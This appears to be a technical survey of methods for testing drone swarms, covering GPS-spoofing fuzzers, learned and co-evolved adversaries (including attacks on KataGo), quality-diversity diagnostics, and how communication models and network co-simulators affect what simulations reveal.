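The fuzzer has to choose which drone gets the false position, which other drone to watch, and whether the error points left or right. Five drones give 40 combinations and 15 give 420. Simulating all of them with many different timings would be slow, so the 2023 version of SwarmFuzz first estimates which combinations are the most promising:

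1. It runs the mission once without any error. If nothing collides, it finds the moment when the drones were closest together on average, because they should influence one another most strongly then.
2. It draws a graph, with a point for each drone. If an error in drone B's position would push drone A towards the obstacle, it draws an arrow from A to B. The distance between the two drones determines the arrow's weight.
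3. It ranks the drones with PageRank, a method first used for web pages. A drone ranks highly if many arrows lead to it, especially from other drones that rank highly.
4. It starts with the drone that passed closest to the obstacle and pairs it with the drone that seems to influence it most.

For each combination, the fuzzer then searches for a start time and duration that bring the second drone as close as possible to the obstacle. It uses gradient descent, which estimates how small changes in timing affect the distance, then adjusts the timing to reduce it. The fuzzer makes at most 20 attempts per combination.

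Yao and colleagues tested this on a flocking program published in 2018 by the physicist Tamás Vicsek's group, which had already flown on 30 real drones. They ran 100 simulated missions for each swarm size and error size. Without the false position, none of the missions had a collision. With it, the fuzzer found a collision in 21% of missions with 5 drones and a 5-metre error, and in 74% of missions with 15 drones and a 10-metre error.

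These percentages are not accident rates, and they don't prove that size itself makes a swarm more fragile. The drones always started within the same 50-metre range, so larger swarms were more crowded, and a larger swarm gives the fuzzer more combinations to try.

The researchers switched off parts of the method to see which mattered, a test called an ablation. They used 5 drones and a 10-metre error.

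| How the fuzzer chose the drones | How it chose the timing | Missions with a collision found | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence graph | Gradient descent | 49% | 6.93 |
| Influence graph | At random | 12% | 19.85 |
| At random | Gradient descent | 5% | 6.75 |
| At random | At random | 8% | 19.52 |

Neither part did much without the other. If each configuration was tested on 100 missions, as in the main experiment, the differences between 5%, 8% and 12% could be mostly chance. To cause a crash, the error has to come at the right moment and affect a drone with enough influence on the other. RSFuzz's two methods of choosing depended on each other in the same way.

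### When a search finds nothing

The researchers also tried SwarmFuzz on a second program, based on an algorithm that Reza Olfati-Saber published in 2002, and found no failures. SwarmFuzz counts a mission as resilient if it finds no failure in it, so a designer would have concluded that this program was much safer than Vicsek's.

*Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* gives two reasons for the result. The graph was wrong about which drones influenced which in this type of swarm, so most of the combinations chosen from it could not cause a failure. Gradient descent also skipped past the dangerous timing when its steps were too large. The 2023 version's distance measure probably contributed too, because it measured the distance to an obstacle, but the collisions later found in this program were between two drones.

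Much like Swarmbug, the new version measures influence instead of predicting it. For every pair of drones, it compares an error-free mission with missions in which one drone's position is wrong throughout, either to one side or to the other. It keeps the pair if the second drone passes an object on one side in the error-free mission and on the opposite side in a mission with the error. The assumption is that some error lasting only part of the mission should then make the second drone hit the object.

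To find that point, it uses binary search, which repeatedly halves the range of durations. Suppose a drone hits an obstacle if it passes within 1.5 metres of the centre. The search might go like this:

| Duration of the error | Where the second drone passes | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 6 m to the left | |
| 40 s | 10 m to the right | Try the middle, 20 s |
| 20 s | 4 m to the right | Try between 0 and 20 s |
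| 10 s | 2 m to the left | Try between 10 and 20 s |
| 15 s | 1 m to the right | Collision found |

This version found failures in both programs, often in most of the missions:

| Error and swarm size | Vicsek: 2023 version | Vicsek: new version | Olfati-Saber: 2023 version | Olfati-Saber: new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m, 5 drones | 21% | 28% | None | 61% |
| 5 m, 10 drones | 36% | 42% | None | 87% |
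| 5 m, 15 drones | 54% | 83% | None | 97% |
| 10 m, 5 drones | 49% | 49% | None | 75% |
| 10 m, 10 drones | 59% | 65% | None | 99% |
| 10 m, 15 drones | 74% | 94% | None | 100% |
| Average | 48.8% | 60.2% | None | 86.5% |

Olfati-Saber's program, which had looked safe, now had higher failure figures than Vicsek's. The two columns for the new version don't show that Olfati-Saber's program is worse, however, because the missions were different. Vicsek's drones had to pass one obstacle, while Olfati-Saber's explored an area containing 14.

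A search that finds nothing may therefore have missed failures that the swarm is prone to. The rule that *N* clean runs put the failure rate below about 3/*N* applies to missions chosen at random, but a search chooses its own tests and can run thousands of them without trying the conditions that cause failures. Even when a search does find failures, the rate it reports is only a lower limit on the share of missions that can fail. With 15 drones and a 5-metre error, the 2023 version found failures in 54% of the Vicsek missions and the new one in 83%, so the earlier version had missed a large share of the failures.

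Reversing the program's priorities also didn't remove the problem. Vicsek's program puts formation ahead of obstacle avoidance, so a drone could be pulled into an obstacle. Olfati-Saber's puts avoidance first and lets drones stop. In one of the new failures, a drone stopped at an obstacle with its neighbours crowded around it, and another drone flew into the stopped drone. Designers can tune the weights to account for position errors, and they can have each drone check its GPS reading against its other sensors. The swarm needs to be tested again after either change, because fixes in Adaptive Swarm conflicted.

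### Does a longer error always push a drone further?

Binary search works in the example because a longer error always moves the second drone further to the right. The fuzzer assumes that this holds in general, and therefore that no shorter error can cause a collision if the longest one cannot. The 2023 version similarly assumed that the miss distance falls to a single low point and then rises.

This is doubtful in a swarm. Suppose the drones take 15 seconds to adjust to a false position and reach the obstacle after 60. If the error lasts for the whole mission, they settle into a slightly shifted formation long before the obstacle, and the second drone may pass on its usual side. If the error ends after 55 seconds, the first drone moves back towards its proper place just as the group reaches the obstacle, and the second may swerve after it and crash. The missions with no error and with a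 full-length error look alike, so the fuzzer discards the pair without trying 55 seconds. The new version also starts every error at the beginning of the mission, so it never tests errors that begin just before the obstacle.

A change of side doesn't guarantee a collision either. An avoidance rule might send the drone 4 metres to the left when the error lasts 12.0 seconds and 4 metres to the right when it lasts 12.1. Repeatedly halving the range of durations will then narrow in on the change from left to right without finding a crash. The search wastes time but doesn't raise a false alarm, because the fuzzer reports a failure only when the simulated drones collide or stop making progress.

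The published results don't show how often the assumption fails. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* suggests that a wide range of timings may cause a collision in Vicsek's program, because choosing them at random worked almost as well as binary search. But the same discussion reports that random timing found no failures in that program. A wide range of dangerous timings would still fit the assumption if it formed a single unbroken stretch.

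Designers could check the assumption on a small swarm of 5 drones. They could give one drone at a time an error that starts at the beginning of the mission, testing both left and right and every duration from 1 to 120 seconds in one-second steps. This would take 1,200 missions, since each run shows how all the other drones respond. At about two minutes per mission, one computer would finish in 40 hours. If these missions included collisions that the fuzzer had missed, the designers would know not to trust the fuzzer when it found no collisions in a swarm of 15.

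## Searching with opponents that learn

The fuzzers described so far disturb a swarm with one extra drone or one false position. In a contest, a swarm faces a whole opposing team that reacts to what it does. Testers usually call the swarm under test Blue and its opponent Red. The simplest Red follows a script, but Red can also learn, over thousands of simulated contests, how to make Blue fail.

### What a script leaves out

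*Critical Infrastructure Defense Against Aerial Swarms Under Sensing Uncertainty* (2026) reports a simulation in which defenders intercepted all ten attacking drones. The drones followed four preset movement patterns, two of them random, so the result doesn't show whether an attacker that studied the defenders' habits could get past them. *Game-Theoretic Drone Swarm Defense* (2026) uses attackers that evade as well as attackers that don't, but both behaviours are fixed in the simulator.

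Varying a script's settings is of limited help because the opponent's plan stays the same. Ten possible speeds, ten heights and ten spacings give 1,000 different opponents, but none of them will expose a weakness in Blue that appears only against another plan. The person who writes the script may also have helped design Blue, and would probably overlook the same things in both.

### Two populations that evolve against each other

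The evolutionary search that designed obstacle courses for a flock of robots bred test cases against one fixed swarm. Competitive co-evolution breeds both sides:

1. **Populations.** The software creates, say, 100 Red controllers and 100 Blue ones at random.
2. **Matches.** Each controller plays several opponents in the simulator.
3. **Scores.** The software averages each controller's results. The average depends on which opponents the controller met, so a high score may only mean that they were weak.
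4. **Selection.** The best controllers on each side survive.
5. **Variation.** The software refills each population with altered copies of the survivors, or with combinations of two of them.
6. **Archive.** It saves some controllers from each generation. Later generations have to play these as well as their current opponents, and the process returns to step 2.

If Blue's software is finished, testers can hold it fixed and evolve only Red. Letting Blue evolve too is more useful during development, because once Blue no longer has its first weakness, Red has to find another.

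Without the archive, the two sides may keep cycling through the same tactics. Suppose each side can use one of three tactics, A, B or C, and the table gives Blue's chance of winning.

| | Red uses A | Red uses B | Red uses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue uses A | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| Blue uses B | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Blue uses C | 80% | 20% | 50% |

As in rock-paper-scissors, tactic A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If Red starts with A, Blue's best reply is C. Red then switches to B, Blue to A, Red to C, Blue to B, and Red back to A. Each switch raises the switching side's chance of winning to 80%, so the testers record six improvements in a row even though Red has returned to its original tactic. They could also be misled if they stopped just after Blue switched to B, because Blue would then beat the current Red 80% of the time, but Red's original tactic would beat Blue just as often.

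With an archive, a tactic's score is its average against all the saved opponents. Once the archive contains Red's A, B and C, each Blue tactic averages 50% and Blue gains nothing by switching. If variation then produces a fourth Blue tactic, D, that wins 60% of the time against each of Red's three, D has the highest average and survives. Without the archive, the search would discard D, because some other tactic always scores 80% against Red's current tactic.

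The archive doesn't remove the problem entirely. While it contains only Red's A and B, Blue's A averages 65% and looks better than Blue's D, although Red's C would easily beat Blue's A. The number of matches also increases as the archive grows, so the software may have to play only a sample of the saved opponents.

### Self-play, frozen teams and leagues

Reinforcement learning improves a controller through practice instead of breeding. The controller, called a policy, is usually a neural network that turns what a drone senses into an action. After each batch of contests, the software adjusts the network so that it is more likely to choose actions that led to reward.

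The most direct test freezes Blue and trains only Red. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), which tests a program that plays Liar's Poker, explains that this turns a contest into an ordinary learning problem, because the opponent no longer changes while the learner practises. The learner's final reward estimates how exploitable the frozen program is.

In self-play, a policy trains against itself or recent copies of itself. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a two-sided version in which the sides take turns training, each against a frozen opponent. The learner may then specialize in beating that opponent and forget how to beat earlier ones, which is the cycling problem. The usual remedy is to train against a pool of past opponents. Some versions choose harder opponents more often, so the learner spends less time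 on those it always beats.

A league keeps a pool for each side and adds new members trained to beat the existing ones. One form, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), plays every Blue policy against every Red one and records the results in a table like the one above. It then calculates the mixture of policies that is hardest to beat, which for the three tactics is one third of each. It trains a new opponent against that mixture, adds it to the pool and starts again.

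The evidence for league training is mixed. *Learning to Contest* (2026) measured how much a selfish member could take from a team of six, on a scale where 1 is a fair share and 6 is the result for an unprotected team. League training kept the figure between 1.20 and 1.51, compared with 1.90 to 2.24 for training against a fixed adversary. But *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that newly trained opponents succeeded about 94% of the time against league-trained policies and 91% to 96% of the time against policies whose two sides had learned independently, so the league made little difference there.

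### What happened to the Go programs

*Adversarial Policies* (2019) trained opponents against frozen controllers for simulated humanoid robots, in contests such as a penalty shootout. The controllers had already trained for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) explains that such an adversarial policy needn't play well, because it can win through moves that lead the other side to act badly.

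Game-playing programs much stronger than any human turned out to have the same weakness. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, a leading Go program, by luring it into serious blunders. Human experts could learn to use the trick themselves.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried to remove the weakness. Over nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo beat the attackers from all the earlier rounds, but the ninth attacker still won 42% of games, even when KataGo used 65,536 steps of search per move. They also trained a separate attacker that had never played the intermediate versions. It won 81% of games at 512 search steps, and its training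 used less than 5% of the computing used for the defence.

*Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organization FAR.AI, reports that attacks on the defended program took more computing to find than attacks on the undefended one. But most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the original trick, which humans easily recognize. KataGo had learned to stop only the particular versions it had met. A swarm trained against its own past opponents could have the same problem.

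### Learned opponents for drone swarms

Early swarm studies trained the swarm but not its enemy. In *Learning Robot Swarm Tactics over Complex Adversarial Environments* (2021), the researchers placed the adversaries by hand. In *A Scalable Reinforcement Learning Approach for Attack Allocation* (2022), the researchers trained a swarm for six hours on a laptop and timed the simulation with 100 drones. The swarm adapted to common forms of attack, but the researchers acknowledged that it still needed testing against an enemy that "acts intelligently".

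*UC-PSRO* (Jiang, 2026) used a league to train both sides. A public US Air Force request for planning software, with a target of 200 drones, motivated the work, but all the ranges and probabilities in the paper are invented. In the main scenario, 25 Blue drones cross a flat map to reach an objective. Red has three fixed air-defence sites, three mobile interceptors and two jammers, of which only the interceptors learn. Blue succeeds if at least 30% of its original drones are at the objective at the same time. The simulator is simple enough to run on one consumer graphics card. Training took about 50 minutes with 25 drones and five hours with 200.

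When no messages were deliberately dropped, the league-trained swarm never completed the mission, while a swarm trained against scripted interceptors succeeded 27% of the time and a simple hand-written rule succeeded every time. The league may not be the cause, because the league-trained swarm also had to learn to follow a commander's changing priorities. A swarm that had to learn this without a league never completed the mission either.

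Jiang then froze the league-trained swarm and the one that had faced scripted interceptors, and trained a new Red against each. Neither swarm was reliably more exploitable than the other. An earlier version of the experiment had a faulty reward, which penalized drones for coming anywhere near a defended objective and gave them nothing for completing the mission. Both swarms learned to stay away, and small differences in how they did so produced an apparent tenfold advantage for the league-trained swarm.

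The weaknesses Jiang documents are therefore mostly in the experiment itself. Besides the faulty reward, the drones' inputs originally left out the objective's location. Every learned policy scored exactly zero in every repetition, and Jiang recommends treating such a uniform result as a sign of a design error rather than too little training.

### Collecting many different failures

A learner that finds one way to win gets no reward for finding another. Fuzzers such as RSFuzz also tend to find the same few flaws repeatedly. Quality-diversity search addresses this by sorting its results. The best-known version, MAP-Elites, divides possible behaviours or situations into cells and keeps the highest-scoring example in each. A new example has to beat only the one in its own cell, so a severe failure in one cell doesn't displace a milder one in another.

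Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, used this method on TiZero, a football program that had trained for 45 days and controls ten outfield players. The search changed the starting positions of the players and the ball. It had 160 cells for the ball's position and 51 reference policies, most of them earlier versions of TiZero, which gave 8,160 slots to fill. It scored each situation by regret:

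regret = *V*(*R*, *T*) − *V*(*T*, *T*)

- *T* is TiZero and *R* is the reference policy.
- *V*(*R*, *T*) is the average result when *R* plays against TiZero from that position. A goal for *R* counts as 1, a goal against it as −1, and no goal as 0.
- *V*(*T*, *T*) is the average result when TiZero takes *R*'s place and plays against itself.

Regret filters out hopeless situations. If TiZero concedes a goal from a position where any team would concede, the reference policy concedes too, and the regret is zero. In about 90% of the situations the search collected, a nominally weaker policy did better than TiZero.

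Several of the weaknesses involved teamwork. TiZero's players passed to teammates who were clearly offside and often failed to pass to a teammate with a better chance of scoring. They also shot into their own goal. Because they always sprinted, they struggled to stop an opponent who walked past them with the ball. Someone scripting a difficult opponent would be unlikely to make it slow. But the search could place players almost anywhere, so some of these situations might never occur in a real match.

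*Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites* (Anne, Syrkis and colleagues, 2025) extends quality-diversity search to both sides of a contest. The researchers, from the IT University of Copenhagen and armasuisse, Switzerland's defence procurement agency, tested their method, GAME, on a battle game with 160 units a side. In each generation, one side evolved against 100 fixed opponents from the other, and then the sides swapped. An image-recognition model compared videos of the battles, so the researchers didn't have to define in advance what made two battles different. A run had 20 generations of 100,000 battles each, and a final tournament added another million.

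In one of three runs, an arms race developed. More and more Red controllers targeted one fragile type of unit, and more and more Blue controllers responded by healing it. Neither behavior became common in the other two runs, so a tester who ran the search only once would probably have missed the arms race.

A follow-up, *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (Anne, Turati and colleagues, 2026), included a chase between two pursuers and two evaders. It scored matches from 0 to 1 and counted anything above 0.5 as a win. With the best selection method, the most successful evading team in a typical run won about 92% of its matches. But every evading team scored about 0.12 or lower against at least one opponent. Three pursuing teams were enough to beat every evading team in the set at least once. Testers could keep a small group like that and rerun it after each software update, which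 would take much less computation than repeating the search.

### Checking whether a win reveals a defect

A learning opponent gets the same reward for exploiting an error in the simulator as for exploiting one in the swarm. Suppose two drones fly head-on at 30 metres per second each, and the simulator checks for collisions every 0.1 seconds. The drones move 6 metres relative to each other between checks. If a collision means coming within 2 metres, they can pass through each other undetected, and the opponent may learn to escape this way. Rerunning the win with checks every 0.01 seconds would reveal the collision, because the drones would move only 0.6 metres relative to each other between checks.

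Red may also win by doing something no real opponent could do, like the RSFuzz disturber that jumped instantly to a new position. Testers can give Red realistic limits on speed, acceleration and battery life. They should also limit its information, since a policy that reads Blue's exact positions from the simulator has more information than any real sensor could provide. The attackers in the Go experiments could consult a copy of KataGo's network while choosing their moves. Designers may want to allow similar access when testing their own swarm, because it makes weaknesses easier to find, but the resulting win rate doesn't predict how often an attacker without that access would win.

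Some of Red's wins are uninformative because Blue had no chance. Testers can use Samvelyan and colleagues' comparison here too, by putting an older version of Blue, or a simple rule, into the same contest. If the substitute does better, Blue has a weakness, but if every version loses, Red may just have had too many drones.

Even a genuine weakness may not be an emergent failure, since Blue's drones might lose because each of them turns too slowly. Counterfactual runs can help distinguish individual faults from emergent failures. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that adversarial tests also miss failures that start within the team, without an opponent. Their method compares the agents' own predictions. If two agents share the same reward, but one predicts a total of 100 from a starting position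 and the other predicts 20, the position is worth testing. In most of their experiments, this exposed more failures than random or genetic search alone. The method works only for software that makes such predictions, and it misses disagreements that arise later in a mission. The experiments also counted any unusually low reward as a failure, so they don't establish that poor coordination caused each one.

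The failures Red finds also depend on its reward. If Red earns points only for stopping Blue's mission, it has no incentive to provoke collisions within Blue or unintended engagements. In the battle game that Anne and colleagues used, grenadiers' blasts hurt both sides, and each side scored points for all damage to the other, whoever caused it, so Red could gain by getting Blue to hurt itself. A tester looking for unintended engagements could reward Red only when Blue hits something its operators had not approved.

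### When no opponent wins

If Red never wins, it may have learned badly. In Tseng and colleagues' experiment, three of the nine KataGo versions lost relatively few games to the attackers trained against them. The researchers concluded that these versions were no more robust than the final one, and that their attackers had got stuck during training. In Jiang's test of the frozen swarms, each new Red trained for 80 rounds, or 640 missions at the study's standard eight per round. Jiang accepts that this may have been too few.

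Results also depend on the test settings. The separate attacker that beat KataGo in 81% of games at 512 search steps won only 4% at 4,096, according to the research team's page *Iterated adversarial training*. Testers who tried only the higher setting might have concluded that the defence worked, although the ninth attacker could still beat it at that setting.

A trained opponent isn't always the most dangerous one. When *Learning to Contest* audited its league-trained team, a simple adversary that claimed everything it could took more than the trained adversary did when competition was most intense. The team could deter the trained adversary but not the simple one. Testers should keep their scripted opponents and run them alongside several learned ones that start from different random policies. They can also plant a known flaw in a copy of Blue, such as a rule that sends two drones to the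 same point, and train Red against that copy. If Red doesn't find the planted flaw, its failure to beat the real Blue is very weak evidence that Blue is robust.

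## How communications models change what a simulation finds

If a simulator delivers every message instantly, no fuzzer or learned opponent can find a failure that depends on a late one. Many designers also make optimistic assumptions about communication when they build their software. Kondo, Figueroa and colleagues (2023), in *Robust MADER*, compared nine earlier planners for groups of drones and found that only two could handle communication delay.

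### From perfect links to emulated radios

The models below run from the simplest to the most detailed.

| Model | A message arrives if | Failures it can produce | Failures it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect links | Always, with no delay | Standstills caused by avoidance rules; crashes caused by a false position that every drone receives | Failures caused by lost or late messages |
| Fixed radius | The receiver is within, say, 500 m | A swarm that splits into groups out of contact | Loss between close neighbours; links that work in only one direction |
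| Random loss | A random draw says so | Missed orders; two drones taking the same task | Long silences; losses that affect many drones at once |
| Signal strength with terrain | The calculated signal is strong enough | A drone that goes silent behind a building | Transmissions that interfere with one another |
| Shared channel | The signal is strong enough and no other transmission drowns it out | Loss and delay that grow as more drones transmit | Faults in the real networking software |
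| Emulated radios | The real networking software delivers it over a modelled radio link | Routing errors; overflowing message queues | Anything the modelled link leaves out |

A fixed communication radius is a poor model of real radio. In open air, signal strength falls with the square of distance. *BotNet* (Selden, Zhou et al., 2021) used measurements in which the weakest signals were about 40 decibels below this prediction, or one ten-thousandth of the expected power. At 10 metres, a signal that weak is only as strong as an open-air signal at 1 kilometre. A 10-metre radius would therefore exclude many working links, and a 1-kilometre radius would include many that don't work.

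Dropping messages independently at random can reproduce a link's average loss rate, but not the way losses cluster. *ROS-NetSim* (Calvo-Fullana, Mox and colleagues, 2021) simulated two drones patrolling among buildings in an area of 180 by 120 metres. With a clear line of sight, they exchanged about 8 megabits per second. When they were over 100 metres apart with several buildings in the way, the link practically disappeared for about 20 seconds. In that time, a drone that reports its position ten times a second would lose about 200 reports in a row. If a simulator dropped 20% of messages independently, the probability of losing any particular 200 in a row would be about 10⁻¹⁴⁰.

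Missing consecutive updates does more harm than missing scattered ones. *Control-Certified Wireless Resource Allocation for Digital-Twin-Enabled UAV Swarms* (Luo, Wang and Cheng, 2026) models a controller whose position estimate gains a fixed amount of variance in every cycle without an update. If that amount is 1 square metre and the estimate starts out exact, nine misses in a row raise the typical error to 3 metres, whereas nine misses separated by successful updates never raise it above 1 metre.

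Losses can also affect many drones at once. Suppose every drone has to confirm an order within one second, the channel has 100 transmission slots in that second, and each drone picks a slot at random. If two drones pick the same slot, neither confirmation gets through. About 9% of confirmations fail with 10 drones, 39% with 50, and 92% with 250. A tester who measured 9% with 10 drones and used that rate to simulate 250 would miss that most confirmations fail.

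Repeating messages works well against independent losses but makes collisions worse. If each of the 250 drones sends three copies, the chance that its confirmation gets through falls from 8% to less than 0.2%. Many real radios listen before they transmit, which avoids most collisions but adds delay. Listening doesn't help when two drones are out of range of each other and both transmit to a third drone between them.

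Even a detailed network simulator may leave out failures caused by competition for a channel. Luo and colleagues use ns-3, a widely used open-source network simulator, but they give each transmission its own time slot, so transmissions never overlap. *FlyNetSim* (Baidya, Shaikh and Levorato, 2018) does model competition for a Wi-Fi channel. A command took about 0.24 milliseconds to reach a hovering drone when the channel was otherwise empty, 4.2 milliseconds with five other busy devices, and 7.1 milliseconds with ten. A delay of 7 milliseconds would hardly affect collision avoidance, but with ten extra devices packets also went missing, which reduced the quality of a video stream by more than 13 decibels. The average delay therefore understates the damage.

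### What a late message does

Suppose two drones are closing at 20 metres per second, and a ground computer calculates their separation from positions that are 0.3 seconds old. The drones are 20 × 0.3 = 6 metres closer than the computer calculates, so if it puts them 10 metres apart, they are 4 metres apart. A drone that does the calculation itself has its own current position, so its error depends only on how far its neighbour has moved in those 0.3 seconds. That is 3 metres if both are flying at 10 metres per second, and 6 metres if the drone is hovering while its neighbour approaches at 20 metres per second.

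Dead reckoning removes most of this error if the message includes the measurement time. If the neighbour has braked at 5 m/s² since its last report, dead reckoning will be wrong by only 23 centimetres after 0.3 seconds. A late plan is harder to correct, because a drone can't work out a neighbour's new route from its old one.

MADER, a planner from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, can miss conflicts between routes when messages are delayed. Each drone plans a route around the routes it has received from the others, checks it, looks once more for new messages, then commits to the route and broadcasts it. If two drones commit 10 milliseconds apart and messages take 50 milliseconds to arrive, neither receives the other's route before committing, and the routes may cross.

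Robust MADER adds a waiting period. A drone broadcasts its new route as a proposal but keeps flying the old one while it checks the proposal against every message it receives. If it finds a conflict, it discards the proposal. Kondo and colleagues proved that this prevents collisions as long as the wait is at least as long as the longest delay, but the proof doesn't cover lost messages.

They tested the planners with ten simulated drones swapping places across a circle with a radius of 10 metres, at up to 10 metres per second. Between conditions, they changed only the delay and Robust MADER's waiting period, which they lengthened to match. The table gives the share of 100 runs without a collision.

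| Added delay | MADER | Robust MADER | EGO-Swarm | EDG-Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 95% | 100% | 34% | 100% |
| 50 ms | 92% | 100% | 27% | 100% |
| 100 ms | 87% | 100% | 27% | 99% |
| 200 ms | 72% | 100% | 48% | 99% |
| 300 ms | 70% | 100% | 29% | 99% |

MADER's collisions rose from 5% to 30% of runs as delay increased, so a tester who simulated only perfect links would have greatly underestimated its risk. EGO-Swarm, another decentralized planner, collided in most runs even without added delay and did not get steadily worse with more, so delay was probably not its main problem. EDG-Team did well, but it switches to a central planner when drones are crowded. Robust MADER had one deadlock in 100 runs at 0 milliseconds of added delay and another at 50.

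The collision rates also depend on the simulation itself. An earlier paper with the same short title, *Robust MADER* (Kondo, Tordesillas and colleagues, 2022), reported that MADER collided in 15%, 38% and 42% of runs of the same circle test at delays of 0, 50 and 100 milliseconds. The 2023 paper reports 5%, 8% and 13%, calls the differences slight, and attributes them to tuning, better code for adding delay, and chance. But chance alone is very unlikely to explain a drop from 42% to 13% over 100 runs. The two papers also used different computers, and in both, the real delays exceeded the intended ones because the computer couldn't keep up.

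Flights with six real drones gave similar results. In five one-minute flights with MADER, a separate safety system detected seven potential collisions. In five with Robust MADER, it detected none, but the drones stopped for longer, an average of 9.7 seconds per flight compared with 2.5. On a mesh network, in which drones exchange messages directly instead of through a router, the average delay was 49.8 milliseconds and the longest was 483. The waiting period was 50 milliseconds, so the condition for the proof failed about a quarter of the time, although the drones still didn't collide. A simulation with a constant 50-millisecond delay would never have violated that condition.

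Cheap radios can be even slower outdoors. Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026), in *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, flew eight quadcopters that repeatedly calculated the space each might reach in the next 4 seconds and broadcast it to the others. Each round of checking took about half a second, including 300 to 500 milliseconds for broadcasting. The shortest of these broadcast delays is about as long as the longest delay in the MADER tests. The drones avoided all collisions, but outdoor tests like this are rare. Of 330 swarm papers that Phillips and colleagues surveyed, 8% included outdoor experiments and 1% flew more than three drones outdoors.

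In other recent work, the effect of lost messages depends on what the messages are for. In *Communication-Aware Asynchronous Distributed Trajectory Optimization for UAV Swarm* (2025), six drones plan routes together. When each link worked half the time, the routes were much the same as with perfect links but took longer to calculate. The paper advises against using the method when links work only 30% of the time. *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims* (2026) proves that its drones won't collide even if others disappear or join, because they detect and avoid neighbours using sensors that CCAST's drones lacked. Packet loss could spoil that swarm's formation, but it shouldn't cause a collision unless the sensors fail too.

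In *SwarmNxt* (2026), six real drones flew for about two hours in total without a collision, but only 0.2% of packets were lost, too few to show how the drones would cope with a bad network. *Localization-Uncertainty-Aware UAV Swarm Search for GNSS-Denied Maritime Surveillance* (2026) presents a method that assumes instant, loss-free messages, so it includes a more demanding test on 14 simulated drones, with message delays of 20, 50 and 200 milliseconds, realistic flight physics and errors in measuring distance.

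### Keeping two simulators in step

Testers can get realistic delays by connecting a flight simulator to a network simulator, a technique called co-simulation. Replaying recorded radio conditions isn't enough, because a lost message changes where a drone flies, and its new position affects whether the next message arrives.

The two simulators handle time differently. A flight simulator advances in fixed steps, perhaps a millisecond each. A network simulator jumps from one event to the next, such as the start of a transmission or its arrival. ROS-NetSim, which works with the common robotics framework ROS, coordinates them through a fixed time window:

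1. The flight simulator moves the drones forward by one window, while the network simulator processes all the events in the same window.
2. Each waits until the other has finished.
3. The flight simulator passes on the drones' positions and any obstacles between them.
4. The network simulator releases the messages that have arrived, and the next window begins.

The window length is a compromise. The table compares two window lengths for a ten-minute mission, assuming each exchange between the simulators takes 2 milliseconds of computing time.

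| | 1 ms window | 100 ms window |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated delay of a message that should take 5 ms | 5 to 6 ms | 5 to 105 ms |
| Distance closed in that time at 20 m/s | 10 to 12 cm | 10 cm to 2.1 m |
| Exchanges between simulators | 600,000 | 6,000 |
| Computing time for exchanges | 20 minutes | 12 seconds |

With the long window, a question and answer that should take 10 milliseconds would take between 105 and 205. Drones using a planner as sensitive to delay as MADER might then collide because of the simulator's timing rather than their own network. The network simulator also treats radio conditions as constant within each window, although a drone flying at 18 metres per second covers 1.8 metres in 100 milliseconds and could pass behind a wall.

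FlyNetSim instead ties both simulators to the computer's clock. It marks each message with the time it enters the network simulator, ns-3. If ns-3 finishes early, FlyNetSim holds the message until the right moment. If ns-3 falls behind, Baidya and colleagues propose freezing the drones until it catches up. Without this step, ns-3 either drifts out of step with the drones or discards late events. A message could then disappear because the computer was slow, and a tester might mistake this for a radio failure. Runs are also harder to repeat because they depend on the computer's speed.

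CORNET, which Acharya and colleagues introduced in 2020, puts the events from both simulators into one list and processes them one at a time. This avoids a fixed window, but *SynchroSim* (2022) warns that the clock can accumulate rounding errors. For instance, adding 0.1 seconds ten times on a computer gives slightly less than 1 second. Such an error could reverse the order of two nearly simultaneous events.

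### The main tools and their limits

The tools differ in what they connect and how many drones they have handled.

| Tool | What it connects | Reported size |
|---|---|---|
| AVENS | X-Plane flight simulator and OMNeT++ network simulator | At most 20 drones |
| CUSCUS | FL-AIR drone simulator and ns-3 | Up to 30 drones |
| FlyNetSim | ArduPilot flight software and ns-3 | 70 drones on Wi-Fi or 40 on LTE, on a laptop |
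| ROS-NetSim | A choice of simulators | 2 drones, with a 1 ms window |
| BotNet | A simple swarm simulator and a mesh network simulator | 50 drones with the full network, 2,500 with signal strength only |

The figures for AVENS and CUSCUS come from Baidya and colleagues, who built a competing tool. They point out that AVENS passes only the number and positions of the drones to the network simulator, so commands and sensor data never travel through the simulated network. AVENS could therefore show that two drones had lost contact, but not how they responded.

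In BotNet, simulating the full network for 50 drones took about 496 milliseconds per time step, 60 times as long as the 8.3 milliseconds needed to model signal strength alone. The drones also needed an average of nearly 2,500 steps to form a network, so the simulation ran for about 20 minutes before the task began. With more than 100 drones, the network never formed. With signal strength alone, a step for 2,500 drones took 2.3 seconds.

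The US Naval Research Laboratory's EMANE imitates the radios and runs real networking software on top of them. *Menes* (2020) describes models for Wi-Fi, time-slotted radios and LTE, plus a basic one that treats the link as a simple pipe. In *Dynamic Routing for Flying Ad Hoc Networks* (2014), each drone's networking software ran in its own container, a separate compartment on the computer, and EMANE calculated the links from logged flight positions. This method is good for testing how messages find a route through the network, but it cannot reveal a collision caused by a lost message, because logged drones can't change course in response. EMANE also runs in real time, so 10,000 ten-minute missions would take one set-up 69 days.

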